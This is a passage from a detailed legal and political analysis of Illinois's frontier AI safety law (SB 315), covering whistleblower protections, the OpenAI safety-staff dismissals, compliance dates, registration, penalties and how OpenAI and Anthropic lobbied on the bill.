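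The ban on retaliation is awkwardly worded. Read literally, it prohibits a "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that retaliates, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover a manager who fires one person without a policy for doing so. A court would probably reject that argument because it would defeat much of the section's purpose. In any case, the Whistleblower Act prohibits retaliatory action directly.

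Every frontier developer must also give covered employees clear notice of their rights and responsibilities. It can do this by keeping a notice on display in every workplace, giving new staff an equivalent notice and periodically sending one to remote workers. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they all acknowledge it.

### The anonymous internal channel

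Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report the same two kinds of information anonymously. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, so an honest suspicion may be enough.

Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. Since it may not know who that person is, it will need a way to communicate anonymously in both directions, such as a website where the employee logs in with a case number. Anonymity will be hard to preserve. If only four people worked on a test, a detailed complaint about it could easily reveal who wrote the complaint.

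The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This makes it harder for middle managers to hide a complaint and for directors to claim later that they knew nothing. But the Act does not require the company to tell officers and directors sooner, even when the danger is urgent.

If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share it with that person, but the Act does not expressly forbid the company from doing so. The Act also seems to require the company to share the report with the other officers, even if they work for the accused. A careful company would instead send a complaint about its chief executive only to independent directors.

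### What the Whistleblower Act adds

Section 20 does not give employees a way to sue, and retaliation is not among the violations that carry the Act's main civil penalties. Didech's bill would have let the Attorney General seek a penalty for any violation by a large developer. Under the final law, an employee who loses her job has to rely mainly on the Whistleblower Act.

The Illinois General Assembly added a clause to that statute prohibiting retaliation against any employee who in good faith discloses or threatens to disclose a violation of the AI law. The table compares this clause with Section 20 and the Whistleblower Act's existing rules on disclosures.

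| | Section 20 | Whistleblower Act, existing rules | Whistleblower Act, new clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report? | Covered employees | Any employee | Any employee |
| What can they report? | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | A violation of any state or federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | A violation of the Act |
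| What standard applies? | Reasonable cause | Good-faith belief | Good faith |
| Who can receive the report? | The five listed recipients | Mainly government agencies, courts, supervisors, principal officers and board members | No list |
| Can the employee sue? | No | Yes | Yes |

The existing rules are broader than Section 20, and their standard is easier to meet. They cover recruiters as well as safety researchers, and the danger does not have to involve a catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, which took effect in January 2025, replaced "reasonable cause" with a good-faith belief, but the legislature then used the older, stricter test in Section 20.

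The most important feature of the new clause is that it doesn't list who can receive a protected report. An employee who told METR, an auditor or a newspaper that her company had violated the Act could therefore argue that the clause protects her. The existing rules support this argument because they already cover reports to officials and superiors about violations of any state law, so the clause would add little unless it covered reports to others. But the legislature had already added a similarly worded clause for an unrelated law, so it may only have wanted to mention the new Act by name.

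Even on the broad reading, the clause covers only disclosures of violations. An employee who told a newspaper about a dangerous model would have no protection under it if the company had followed every rule. A company might also argue that the clause applies only if a violation actually occurred, since it refers to disclosing "any violation" and doesn't mention an employee's belief that one occurred.

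The Whistleblower Act also protects employees who refuse to take part in something they believe in good faith is illegal. A researcher could therefore be protected for refusing to write a false risk summary, even without first reporting anyone.

### Remedies for retaliation

An employee who wins a Whistleblower Act case can obtain whatever is necessary to make her whole. FindLaw's *Damages and penalties for the employee* lists the main remedies:

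- a court order to stop the retaliation;
- reinstatement with the same seniority;
- back pay with 9% annual interest for a limited period, and front pay (compensation for future earnings);
- up to $10,000 in liquidated damages;
- litigation costs, including reasonable attorney's fees;
- a $10,000 civil penalty, which the employer pays to the employee.

The two $10,000 sums would mean little to a leading AI company or a well-paid researcher. Back pay could be worth far more. Because the list is not exhaustive, an employee might also seek compensation for company shares lost when she was dismissed.

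The Attorney General can also investigate, using subpoenas and sworn questioning, and then sue. The state can seek the same remedies for the employee, plus a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each repeat violation within five years. An employer has a defense if it acted solely for reasons other than the employee's protected conduct. If a company fired someone partly for losing a laptop and partly for calling the Attorney General, it could not use this defense.

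### The wrong section number

The Act exempts several kinds of documents from public-records requests, including "any covered employee report made under Section 30". But the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. Section 30 preserves duties and remedies under other laws and does not cover employee reports.

The section number cited in the exemption for employee reports is almost certainly a drafting error. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, put the protections in Section 20 but had no exemption for employee reports. A second Senate amendment added the exemption with the wrong number. The drafters may have taken the number from Didech's earlier bill, which put the whistleblower protections in Section 30.

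Someone seeking an employee's report could argue that the exemption covers nothing. A court would probably read "Section 30" as "Section 20", because the exemption would otherwise have no effect. A separate exemption should cover reports that describe a critical safety incident. The error matters more for other reports, such as those about a broken commitment in a framework, although the state's general exemptions for private information and investigations might protect some of them. The legislature should correct the digit so that employees don't have to rely on a court's interpretation.

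### The OpenAI dismissals

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

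OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. In an October 9 statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

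The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 8 letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They write that Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. They say Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and that she told the executive within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. The three also deny leaking information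 to the press about a less monitorable model design.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they have a stake in the dispute, and they acknowledge that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. OpenAI has not published its evidence, but employers often keep personnel matters private, so this doesn't show that the evidence is weak.

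The Act was not in force, so it could not have protected anyone. If the same events happened in 2027, at a company and in a place that the Act clearly covered, Korbak and Balesni would probably be covered employees because they worked on monitoring and incidents. Wang might be as well, since she helped lead the company's safety-case program.

The Act would not help them if OpenAI's account is right, because it does not excuse unrelated breaches of confidentiality. Even if Korbak's account is right, Section 20 might not protect him, because it does not list METR as a recipient of protected reports. The new Whistleblower Act clause could protect him if he had told METR about a violation of SB 315, but not if he had only discussed a dangerous model or the causes of an incident.

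Balesni's best argument would rely on his conversations with board members and senior executives. The letter says he discussed his work with them, and they could count as people with authority over him. But he would have to show that he told them about a violation or a specific danger, and that the company retaliated because of it. A warning that models in general are becoming harder to monitor might not be specific enough.

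A disclosure to an outside evaluator might include trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, and the evaluator might have no power to fix the problem. These are good reasons not to protect every such disclosure, but they are much weaker when the company itself has brought in the evaluator and agreed on confidentiality rules. The legislature could add such evaluators, and the annual auditor, to the list of recipients. Companies could still punish staff who shared information unrelated to a danger or violation.

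### Employees outside Illinois

It is also unclear whether these protections cover employees who work outside Illinois, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco.

Section 20, like the framework and audit duties, does not specify where it applies, and one of its notice options refers to "any workplace maintained by the frontier developer". Limiting it to staff who work in Illinois would also exclude many of the people best placed to report a danger. But "any workplace" may not be clear enough to overcome the presumption that a state law applies only within the state.

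The Illinois Whistleblower Act defines an employer as an entity with at least one employee in Illinois, so a developer with a single salesperson in Chicago would qualify. The definition does not settle whether one of its researchers in San Francisco could sue under Illinois law. Until a court decides, she would be wise to check what protection she has under California and federal law before relying on the act.

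## Start dates, registration and penalties

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers will need a registration on file with IEMA-OHS to keep operating in Illinois. Several duties have their own start dates, and law firms disagree about what applies in the first year.

| Date | What begins or falls due | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Registration and fees | Section 18 |
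| January 1, 2027 | Transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports, employee protections and the ban on misleading statements | Section 99, which sets the start date for the whole Act |
| January 1, 2028 | Safety framework | Section 10(a) |
| January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later | Annual audit | Section 10(d) |
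| January 1, 2029 | IEMA-OHS's first yearly report to the legislature and the governor | Section 15(g) |

### What applies in 2027

The Act sets no later start date for transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports, so these requirements begin when it takes effect. Wilson Sonsini reads the law this way, with most provisions starting in 2027 and only the framework and audit requirements starting in 2028. Clark Hill's *Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Creates New Compliance Obligations* (2026) also gives no later date for these reports.

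Other firms give different or unclear dates. A table in Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* puts transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections in 2028, leaving only registration and the ban on false statements for 2027. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before Pritzker signed the bill, dates "transparency reporting" to 2028, though the firm may have meant the framework, which it discusses under the heading of transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the right dates in its opening summary, but a later sentence seems to postpone incident reports and registration to 2028.

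The bill's text supports Wilson Sonsini's reading. The framework subsection opens with "Beginning January 1, 2028", and the audit subsection opens with similar words. Nothing extends either date to the rest of Section 10 or to later sections. A large developer that relied on Shumaker's table could therefore fail to report a critical safety incident in March 2027 and face a fine.

From 2027, a large developer that releases a new model must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted "pursuant to" its safety framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. The mismatch may have arisen when an amendment delayed some duties without adjusting the paragraph on transparency reports. A developer could argue that its transparency report need not include these summaries until 2028, because the legislature can't have wanted summaries of work done under a framework that isn't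 required yet.

That argument is weak for companies that already have a framework written for another state, because the Act's definition of a framework includes those. California has required frameworks since January 2026 and New York will from January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a framework designed to fit all three states' laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). These companies probably have to summarize the assessments they conduct under their existing frameworks. A developer without a framework would have no such assessments to summarize, though it would likely be breaking California's law. The basic items, such as a model's release date and intended uses, don't depend on a framework and are due from 2027.

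Existing frameworks also matter in 2027 because the ban on misleading statements covers what a large developer claims about following its framework. A company that falsely announced it had run every test its California framework requires could violate the Illinois Act months before Illinois required it to run any of them. The state is less likely to be able to fine the company for the missed tests themselves. The penalty section, which has no delayed start date, covers failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", but the duty to comply with one begins only in 2028, and a court would probably not punish a company for breaking it earlier.

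The first internal-use summaries should reach IEMA-OHS around April 1, 2027, if developers follow the normal three-month schedule and that schedule starts the day the Act takes effect. The Act does not set a first due date.

### Companies that qualify later

If a company has trained a frontier model and its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, because the revenue test uses the preceding calendar year's revenue. Its audit duty begins 90 days later, on April 1.

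The 90 days apply only to the audit. The company must have a framework on its website and a registration on file on January 1, perhaps before it has closed its 2028 books. A company near the revenue threshold should track its revenue during the year and prepare both documents in advance.

A company can also become a large frontier developer in the middle of a year. If a technology group with billions in revenue starts training its first frontier model on June 1, 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer that day, and its audit duty begins on August 30. If it plans to train the model in Illinois, it should register before training starts.

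### The disclosure statement

To register, a company files a disclosure statement. Most of it is routine, such as names, addresses and contacts.

The ownership details are more demanding, at least for private companies. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. Beneficial owners are the real owners, even if someone else holds the shares on paper. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%. Google, whose parent Alphabet is publicly traded, might have to name only Alphabet, while a private rival could have to name several venture capital funds.

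The company must renew the statement every year, and sooner if the model's ownership changes or any of the information changes materially. A private developer that raises money often might have to refile each time a new investor passes 5%.

IEMA-OHS will publish a list of the companies that have filed. This will be the first official record of which companies consider themselves large frontier developers, and a notable absence would give the Attorney General a reason to ask questions. The list must leave out contact details and does not have to name the companies' owners. Journalists may still be able to obtain the ownership details through a public-records request, because the Act exempts incident reports from such requests but not disclosure statements. One of the state's general exemptions could still apply.

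### The fee and the daily penalty

Large frontier developers pay the cost of administering the Act. Each year IEMA-OHS estimates that cost, adds any shortfall from earlier years and charges each company its "pro rata share". The Act does not specify how to calculate the shares. If the program cost $2 million and five companies registered, equal shares would be $400,000 each. If shares were based on revenue, the largest companies would pay most of the cost, especially if Alphabet's advertising revenue counted. Under either method, a company that wrongly failed to register would raise its competitors' bills, giving them a reason to report it.

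A person who operates without a current statement, or files false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day the failure continues. IEMA-OHS can impose the penalty after notice and a hearing, without going to court. Morrison Foerster and Clark Hill suggest that the daily penalty also applies to unpaid fees, but the Act seems to let the agency recover only the amount owed. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* correctly separates the daily penalty from the recovery of unpaid fees.

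A full year at $1,000 a day comes to $365,000, less than the fee in the example above. The Attorney General might be able to add much larger fines, because the main fines cover failing to "transmit" a required document, and filing a statement with a state agency arguably counts as transmitting it. An unregistered company would also be operating in Illinois illegally, though the Act has no express procedure for making it stop.

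IEMA-OHS has to prepare a registration form, a fee estimate and channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries, among other things. It appears to have published no form, fee or guidance so far, and in August 2026 its website menu apparently had no entry for AI. The agency may have posted something since, and it could still do so before the deadline.

If no form exists on January 1, a company could send the required information by letter and keep proof of sending it, which should be a good defense at any hearing.

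### The main fines

Under Section 25, the Attorney General can seek a fine from a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or transmit a required document, or produces one that does not comply with the Act;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to have an auditor perform the annual audit;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own safety framework.

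The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Attorney General has to bring a civil action to recover these penalties, although Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* (2026) describes him as able to levy them. The money goes to a state fund, and none of it is set aside for people a model has harmed. According to McDermott, the fund receives settlements and penalties from the Attorney General's consumer protection and corporate cases.

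Only large frontier developers face these fines. The Attorney General would need another law, such as the state's consumer fraud statute, to penalize a smaller company that lied about its model's dangers.

The Act does not specify how to count violations. Unlike the registration penalty, the main fines have no daily rate, so a company that went a year without publishing a framework might owe at most $1 million. The Attorney General could argue that each day or month was a new violation, but the text gives little support for this.

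It is also unclear when a violation counts as "subsequent". Suppose the Attorney General proves five violations in a single lawsuit. If every violation after the first is subsequent, the maximum total penalty is $13 million. If a violation is subsequent only after a court has penalized the company for an earlier one, the maximum is $5 million.

### Whether the fines will deter anyone

OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that rate, a $3 million fine equals about half an hour of revenue. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, it equals a little over two days.

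A company that considered only the fines might find it cheaper to break the law. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, and $1 million is the most a developer could be fined for skipping its first audit. The temptation would be greater before a big launch. OpenAI takes in almost $1 billion a week, so if delaying a launch to finish a safety test cost it even 1% of a week's revenue, it would lose about three times the law's highest fine.

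At the signing ceremony, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue 3 million is not enough", but called the law "a beginning step" (CBS News). Illinois's fines are the same as New York's. Lawmakers there had proposed $10 million, rising to $30 million (about five hours of OpenAI's revenue) for repeat violations, before Governor Hochul negotiated the amounts down. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest".

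Publicity could cost a company more than the penalties, particularly if it sells to other businesses. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) advises companies that buy AI to consider transparency reports, audit summaries and incident disclosures when they choose suppliers. Shumaker suggests that buyers also require suppliers to certify compliance in their contracts. A developer that certified falsely could lose the customer or owe it damages, and a few large corporate contracts could easily be worth more than $3 million.

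Buyers will see less than Thompson Coburn implies, because incident reports to the state are confidential. To learn of incidents, they would have to negotiate for their own notifications, as Shumaker recommends. DLA Piper considers it an open question whether the public audit reports will affect vendors and customers at all. A bad report may not change much if every leading developer has one, as nearly every large platform did in the EU. Embarrassment also doesn't make every company improve, as Pornhub's repeated audit failures in Europe showed.

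Other lawsuits are a more serious threat. Private citizens can't sue under the Act, but Section 30 preserves their rights under existing law. A person injured by a model could sue its developer for negligence. Illinois courts generally treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff. An audit report showing that the developer had skipped a relevant test would greatly strengthen such a case. If an incident killed dozens of people, damages could be far greater than any fine under the Act. Investors could also sue a publicly traded developer that had misled them about its safety practices.

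For the largest companies, lawsuits and lost business probably deter more than the fines do. But both depend on someone finding out, and damages usually depend on someone being hurt, so they do little about a near miss that a company conceals or a skipped test that causes no harm. The fine matters most in those cases, but it is too small to deter these companies.

The legislature could fix this by tying the maximum penalty to revenue, as the EU does for online platforms. A limit of 1% would be about $5 million for the smallest company in the upper tier and $500 million for OpenAI. The state would need no new information to apply the limit, since developers already have to work out their group's revenue to know whether they count as large.

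## How the bill passed, and why OpenAI and Anthropic supported it

When Senator Don Harmon filed SB 315 in January 2025, it made only technical changes to a state lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Illinois legislators keep placeholder bills like this so that they can replace the contents later without starting the process again. In early 2026, lawmakers were considering several other bills on frontier AI, and in May, Senate Democrats replaced the contents of SB 315 with AI legislation.

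### The earlier bills

Two of the earlier bills closely followed California's SB 53. Representative Kimberly Du Buclet filed one of them, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026), on February 2 and gave it the California law's name. It went to the House Rules Committee four days later and apparently no further. Senator Edly-Allen introduced the other, SB 3312, on February 3. Its published text still refers to reporting incidents "to the State of California".

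Representative Didech's HB 4705 was much stricter, and Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version of it, SB 3261.

| | SB 3312 | HB 4705 | SB 315 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 |
| Limit on risk | None | No use or release of a model that poses "unreasonable" catastrophic risk | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
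| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | Always reportable | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Children and chatbots | Not covered | Protection plans and incident reports | Not covered |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Keeping definitions current | A state department recommends changes | The Attorney General can change them | IEMA-OHS can recommend changes |

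SB 315's title, state agency and most of its wording come from SB 3312, while its audit has more in common with the one in Didech's bill. His bill avoided some of the Act's weaknesses. It would have required developers to report stolen weights even if no one had been hurt, and it would have let the Attorney General raise or lower the compute threshold as the technology changed. Safety plans would also have had to cover the use of models for AI research, if that use could materially increase catastrophic risk.

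Edly-Allen switched her support to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in negotiations, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026). She did not say whose red lines they were. The most likely subjects are the ban on unreasonable risk and the child-protection rules, since SB 315 includes neither. Senate Democrats addressed teenagers' use of chatbots in a separate bill.

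### OpenAI and the liability bill

OpenAI and Anthropic were on opposite sides of another Illinois bill that spring, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on February 4, according to PPC Land. The bill would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime with no meaningful human intervention.

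To qualify for the protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and publish a transparency report on the model. It also could not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but ordinary carelessness would not have disqualified it. If a developer had negligently released a model without its biological filters and a terrorist had used it to kill 200 people, the victims' families would have had to prove that the developer was reckless. Oddly, the shield would not have applied if the attack had killed or seriously injured only 90 people.

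OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called the bill "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported SB 3261, the Senate version of Didech's bill. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, told Munis that the approach in SB 3444 was "pretty indefensible". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported the approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

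By late May, according to WIRED, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had called the company's blanket support for the bill an oversight and said OpenAI never supported the liability shield.

The first part of Lehane's account is plausible, because large companies do sometimes endorse bills without reading them closely enough. The second part is harder to accept. OpenAI's earlier statement did not mention liability, which is consistent with the account, but the bill contained very little apart from the liability shield. It required a safety protocol and a transparency report only as conditions for getting the shield, so without the shield a developer could have ignored both.

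### Three weeks in May

The Senate held two long hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI bills. Moore reports that there were also private discussions with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital. On May 13, Senate Democrats presented an eight-bill package with SB 315 at its center. The other bills dealt with subjects such as ticket-buying bots and facial recognition in schools.

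In the Daily Herald's *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate AI*, Cunningham argued for acting because little was happening in Washington and because, by his estimate, California, New York and Illinois together would cover about 40% of the American AI market. He later co-sponsored SB 315, which has no liability shield.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which reproduces the legislature's record of actions, gives these dates:

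| Date (2026) | Action |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Edly-Allen files the first amendment, which replaces the lending text with the AI bill |
| May 13 | The Senate Executive Committee approves it, 13–0 |
| May 19–21 | Edly-Allen files three more amendments |
| May 21 | The Senate adopts all four amendments and passes the bill, 52–5 |
| May 26 | The House Executive Committee approves the bill, 12–0 |
| May 27 | The House passes the bill, 110–0 |
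| May 29 | The record marks the bill as having passed both houses |

Some records date the bill's passage to May 29 because Didech filed a motion to reconsider the House vote on the day it took place and withdrew it two days later, on May 29. Moore puts the first committee vote on a Thursday, which would be May 14, but the record and the Daily Herald put it on Wednesday, May 13. The legislature sent the bill to Pritzker on June 26, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and he signed it ten days later.

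Republican senators cast all five votes against the bill, but many other Republicans supported it. Senator Sue Rezin became a chief co-sponsor the day before the Senate vote, and the House Republican leader, Tony McCombie, became one on the day of the House vote.

The law firm Akerman attributes some of this to the bill's design. It covers risks that few people would oppose regulating, and it relies on disclosure and private auditors instead of the state's own judgment about AI. Supporters could also cite the companies' own findings. According to Schweikert, Scott Wisor of Secure AI testified that three leading developers had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

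### What the second amendment changed

The Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained on May 13 that his neighbor could be an auditor. He was right, because the bill's first amendment required auditors to follow "best practices" but set no qualifications or conflict-of-interest rules. The second amendment, from May 19, has both, along with most of the audit provisions now in the Act.

| Subject | First amendment (May 11) | Second amendment (May 19) |
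|---|---|---|
| First audits | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Who may audit | Any independent third party | A third party with demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer |
| What the auditor reports | Any instance of noncompliance it identifies | Whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations |
| Security | No special rules | The developer may restrict notes and copying, and require work on its premises |
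| The report officials can request | Redacted only where federal law requires it | Redacted for trade secrets, security and the other permitted reasons |
| Publication | No deadline | Within 30 days, with a summary |
| Following an equivalent federal rule | Can replace the duty to report incidents | Can replace the whole Act, if the federal rule also requires audits |

The second amendment made the auditor more credible but reduced what the audit would disclose. Under the first version, the Attorney General could have obtained a nearly complete report on request. The change makes it harder to argue that the Act entitles officials to the unredacted text, because a court could conclude that the legislature considered and rejected giving them that right. The switch to "material deviations" also lets an auditor omit small failures that the first version would have required it to list.

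The second amendment added registration and fees, ruled out private lawsuits under the Act, and stopped cities such as Chicago from regulating frontier models themselves. It also replaced California's definition of a frontier developer with less clear wording, which may or may not cover a startup that adapts someone else's model.

### Who asked for which change

Schweikert reports that the amendments reflected recommendations and requests from IEMA-OHS, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but does not say which group asked for what. Only the auditor qualifications have a fairly clear origin, because Curran raised the problem at a public hearing. He became a co-sponsor two weeks later, on May 27.

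The rest is guesswork based on who stood to benefit. IEMA-OHS had the most obvious reason to want registration and fees, since it has to run the program and pay for it. Anthropic had a reason to want security rules for auditors who would see its confidential documents. A group like Secure AI would want competent auditors with no financial stake in the result, but so might everyone else on the list. Several could have wanted the extra year.

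There is no direct evidence that Anthropic was responsible for the new limits on what officials can see, although it is the only AI developer on the list. Other developers had influence too. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote in the Daily Herald article *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that the company appreciated the chance to engage with policymakers "as the bill took shape".

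### What Anthropic said

Anthropic publicly supported SB 315 from the start. Its lobbyist James Hartmann told the Senate Executive Committee that the company backed the bill. Anthropic also supported Didech's stricter bill. After the House vote on May 27, Fernandez said that "enforceable accountability matters more than ever" as models grow more powerful, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. He told WIRED that the bill would help set a baseline for every leading developer.

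When Pritzker signed the bill, the Illinois Senate Democrats published a statement in which Fernandez called Anthropic "proud to have been the first AI lab to support this bill". Anthropic may have been first, but it publicly supported the bill only shortly before OpenAI, which announced its support on May 13, the day of the committee hearing. Anthropic may have told lawmakers privately before then. In April, it had publicly backed a stricter bill with an audit, while OpenAI was still supporting SB 3444.

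### What OpenAI said

OpenAI consistently said it would prefer a federal law. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told a Senate committee that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could help by adopting "aligned frameworks", as Dougherty reported. In her May 13 statement endorsing SB 315, O'Leary said that laws in the three states were helping to create a nationwide approach in practice.

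Lehane calls this strategy *reverse federalism*. He wants several big states to pass matching laws before Congress acts, so that companies follow the same rules everywhere and Congress has a model to copy. People who want a national rule usually start with Congress. In May, he said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that the plan was modeled on the technology industry's work on data privacy. Congress never passed a general privacy law, but lobbyists persuaded many states to pass nearly identical ones. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations.

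On July 15, nine days after the signing, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed the elements that other states should copy: a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane warned that further additions could lead to "policy creep" and a confusing patchwork of laws, and wrote that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

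### Weighing the explanations

A desire for uniform rules is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's position, because Lehane gave it himself. He told Politico that the big Democratic states were going to regulate AI anyway, and the question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. A company that expects to be regulated anyway has good reason to want the same rules everywhere.

But wanting uniform laws does not explain why OpenAI accepted the audit requirement, which went beyond the laws it wanted Illinois to match. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had expected OpenAI to lobby for an Illinois law without audits, and was pleasantly surprised. His view is credible because he is usually a critic of the company. He accuses OpenAI of weakening the California and New York laws, and it subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. Calvin thinks OpenAI's approach in Illinois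 looks like "a deliberate reset" after it realized that some of its earlier tactics were not working. OpenAI did endorse SB 315 less than a month after the criticism of SB 3444, which fits his explanation, but the explanation is still an inference.

There is also direct evidence that the companies wanted to influence federal law. O'Leary called the Illinois law a playbook for other states and for Congress, and Lehane wrote that building on state laws should make a federal law easier to pass. Fernandez also hoped the federal government would build on the Illinois law. A company that helps write the state laws therefore gets an early say in the national one. Neither company hid this aim, and it is compatible with wanting good rules.

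OpenAI and Anthropic probably supported the bill in part because they already largely met its requirements. Both had frameworks and detailed system cards before Illinois acted, so much of the law would cost them little. The audit is new, but even a $1 million audit would be a tiny expense for either company. They might also benefit if less careful rivals had to spend more on safety. Neither company has cited low cost as a reason for its support, so this explanation is an inference, but a strong one, because companies rarely welcome rules that would seriously disrupt their business.

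Both companies say they want to reduce catastrophic risk, but their actions are better evidence than their statements. Anthropic backed a bill that would have banned it from deploying models with unreasonable risks, and opposed one that would have shielded it from lawsuits. Those positions could have been expensive for Anthropic if lawmakers had agreed with it, although supporting a strict bill carries little risk when the bill is unlikely to pass.

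OpenAI's record is more mixed. It supported the audit, but it also supported SB 3444. Its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a network of political action committees that spent more than $1 million against the congressional campaign of the lead sponsor of New York's law, according to Politico. His funding partly reflects his own politics, so it is limited evidence of the company's position.

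Public opinion probably mattered too. The industry faces growing public opposition, and Lehane told Politico that a government role in AI "gives confidence to the public". A moderate law that reassures people could be valuable to a company that hopes to sell AI to nearly everyone.

### The opponents

The organized opposition came mainly from trade groups. TechNet and Chamber of Progress objected to audits without established standards, the American Innovators Network worried about the effect on startups, and NetChoice testified against the bill. Chamber of Progress lists Google, Amazon and Apple among its partners, but they did not necessarily agree with its letter to lawmakers.

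Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network also used OpenAI's favored argument, consistency between states, against the bill. He told Schweikert that the audit requirement violated the principle of "three states all following the same framework" in the first year of such laws. His objection was valid, since Illinois could have copied an existing law exactly. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding audits to the model it wanted others to copy. Its July list of essential elements includes them, and Lehane wants them in federal law too.

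MultiState notes that advocates had failed to keep an audit requirement in either of the earlier state laws. It credits their success in Illinois partly to a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate, most likely OpenAI. If so, the trade groups were opposing the audit requirement without the help of OpenAI, which had done much to weaken the earlier laws.

### Whether modest rules will become permanent

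Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab supported the bill as a practical step, but told Schweikert that its modest standards might "get locked in as the long-term norm". OpenAI's strategy makes this a reasonable worry. If the goal is for every state to have the same law, companies can oppose a stronger state law because it differs from the others, without arguing that it is a bad idea.

Illinois has already shown that a state can raise the standard and still win OpenAI's support. Terms.Law (2026) contrasts OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's, which it describes as a ratchet because each state goes a little further than the last and the whole industry has to follow.

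Massachusetts may show which approach prevails. According to Terms.Law, Anthropic has supported language there that would require leading companies to use independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. This would go beyond checking whether a company kept its promises and come closer to the outside judgment of risk that Wisor wants next. It is also the kind of addition Lehane has warned states against.

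## How the law relates to California, New York and federal law

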